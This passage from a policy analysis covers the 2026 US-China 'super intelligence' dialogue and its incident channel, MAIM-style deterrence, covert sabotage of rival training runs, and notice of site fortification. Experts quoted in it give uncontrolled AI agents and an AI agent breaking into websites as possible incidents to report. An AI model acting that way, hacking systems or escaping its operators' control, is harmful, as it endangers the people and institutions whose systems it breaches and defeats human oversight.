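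Chinese policy may also be less focused on AGI than people in the debate assume. CNAS describes China's approach as a messy, unfinished mix in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but does not guide the country's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. This fits Mazarr's impression that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest. If this view is correct, most large Chinese data centres serve ordinary customers, and an American planner should start by assuming that any one of them is probably not part of a bid for dominance.

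### The dialogue and its incident channel

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and during Xi's visit to Washington in September they agreed to a regular dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council announced an AI dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents". Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole field, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about AI vastly better than humans. China's foreign ministry kept its own wording but said it respected the American one, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

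Neither wording mentions attacks on AI facilities or limits on protecting them, so the formal understandings against fortification that Hendrycks and colleagues want are still some way off. Arab48's Arabic-language report *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the White House text also omits who will run the channel and which incidents it covers. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were discussing uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Both governments can oppose these dangers without admitting anything about their own plans.

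Experts VOA interviewed expected the channel to start with notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first need a domestic system that required companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents. Nobody VOA quoted expected the channel to cover attacks on AI, which are what MAIM threatens.

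A channel between Washington and Beijing could still be useful if an incident happened. If the fire in the UAE had happened at an American site in peacetime, Beijing could have used the channel to deny responsibility while the operator was still reporting unexplained objects. Washington would have had some reason to doubt the denial, but it could have asked questions before acting.

Covert sabotage would put more strain on the arrangement. If a developer reported an unexplained training failure, Washington might warn Beijing in case the same fault was affecting Chinese systems. If Chinese hackers had caused the failure, Chinese officials would have to either lie through the channel or reveal the operation. If Washington discovered a lie, it would have little reason to believe Beijing's explanation of a new underground site through the same channel. Relying on covert sabotage therefore makes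 it harder for a state to reassure its rival.

Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. This is a smaller version of the problem Daley found in inspections, since a detailed account of an incident may also reveal how a system works and where it is weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, was also cautious because, in his view, China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

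*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments planned further talks by November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings.

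Notice of protective construction would fit that last aim. A government could use the channel to say that it was about to strengthen a site, when the work would finish, and whether it was responding to drones or to a break-in by its own agents. The rival could compare this explanation with its satellite images. But the notice would also tell the rival how long it had to attack before the work was finished, so a government would be unlikely to give it unless it already thought an attack improbable.
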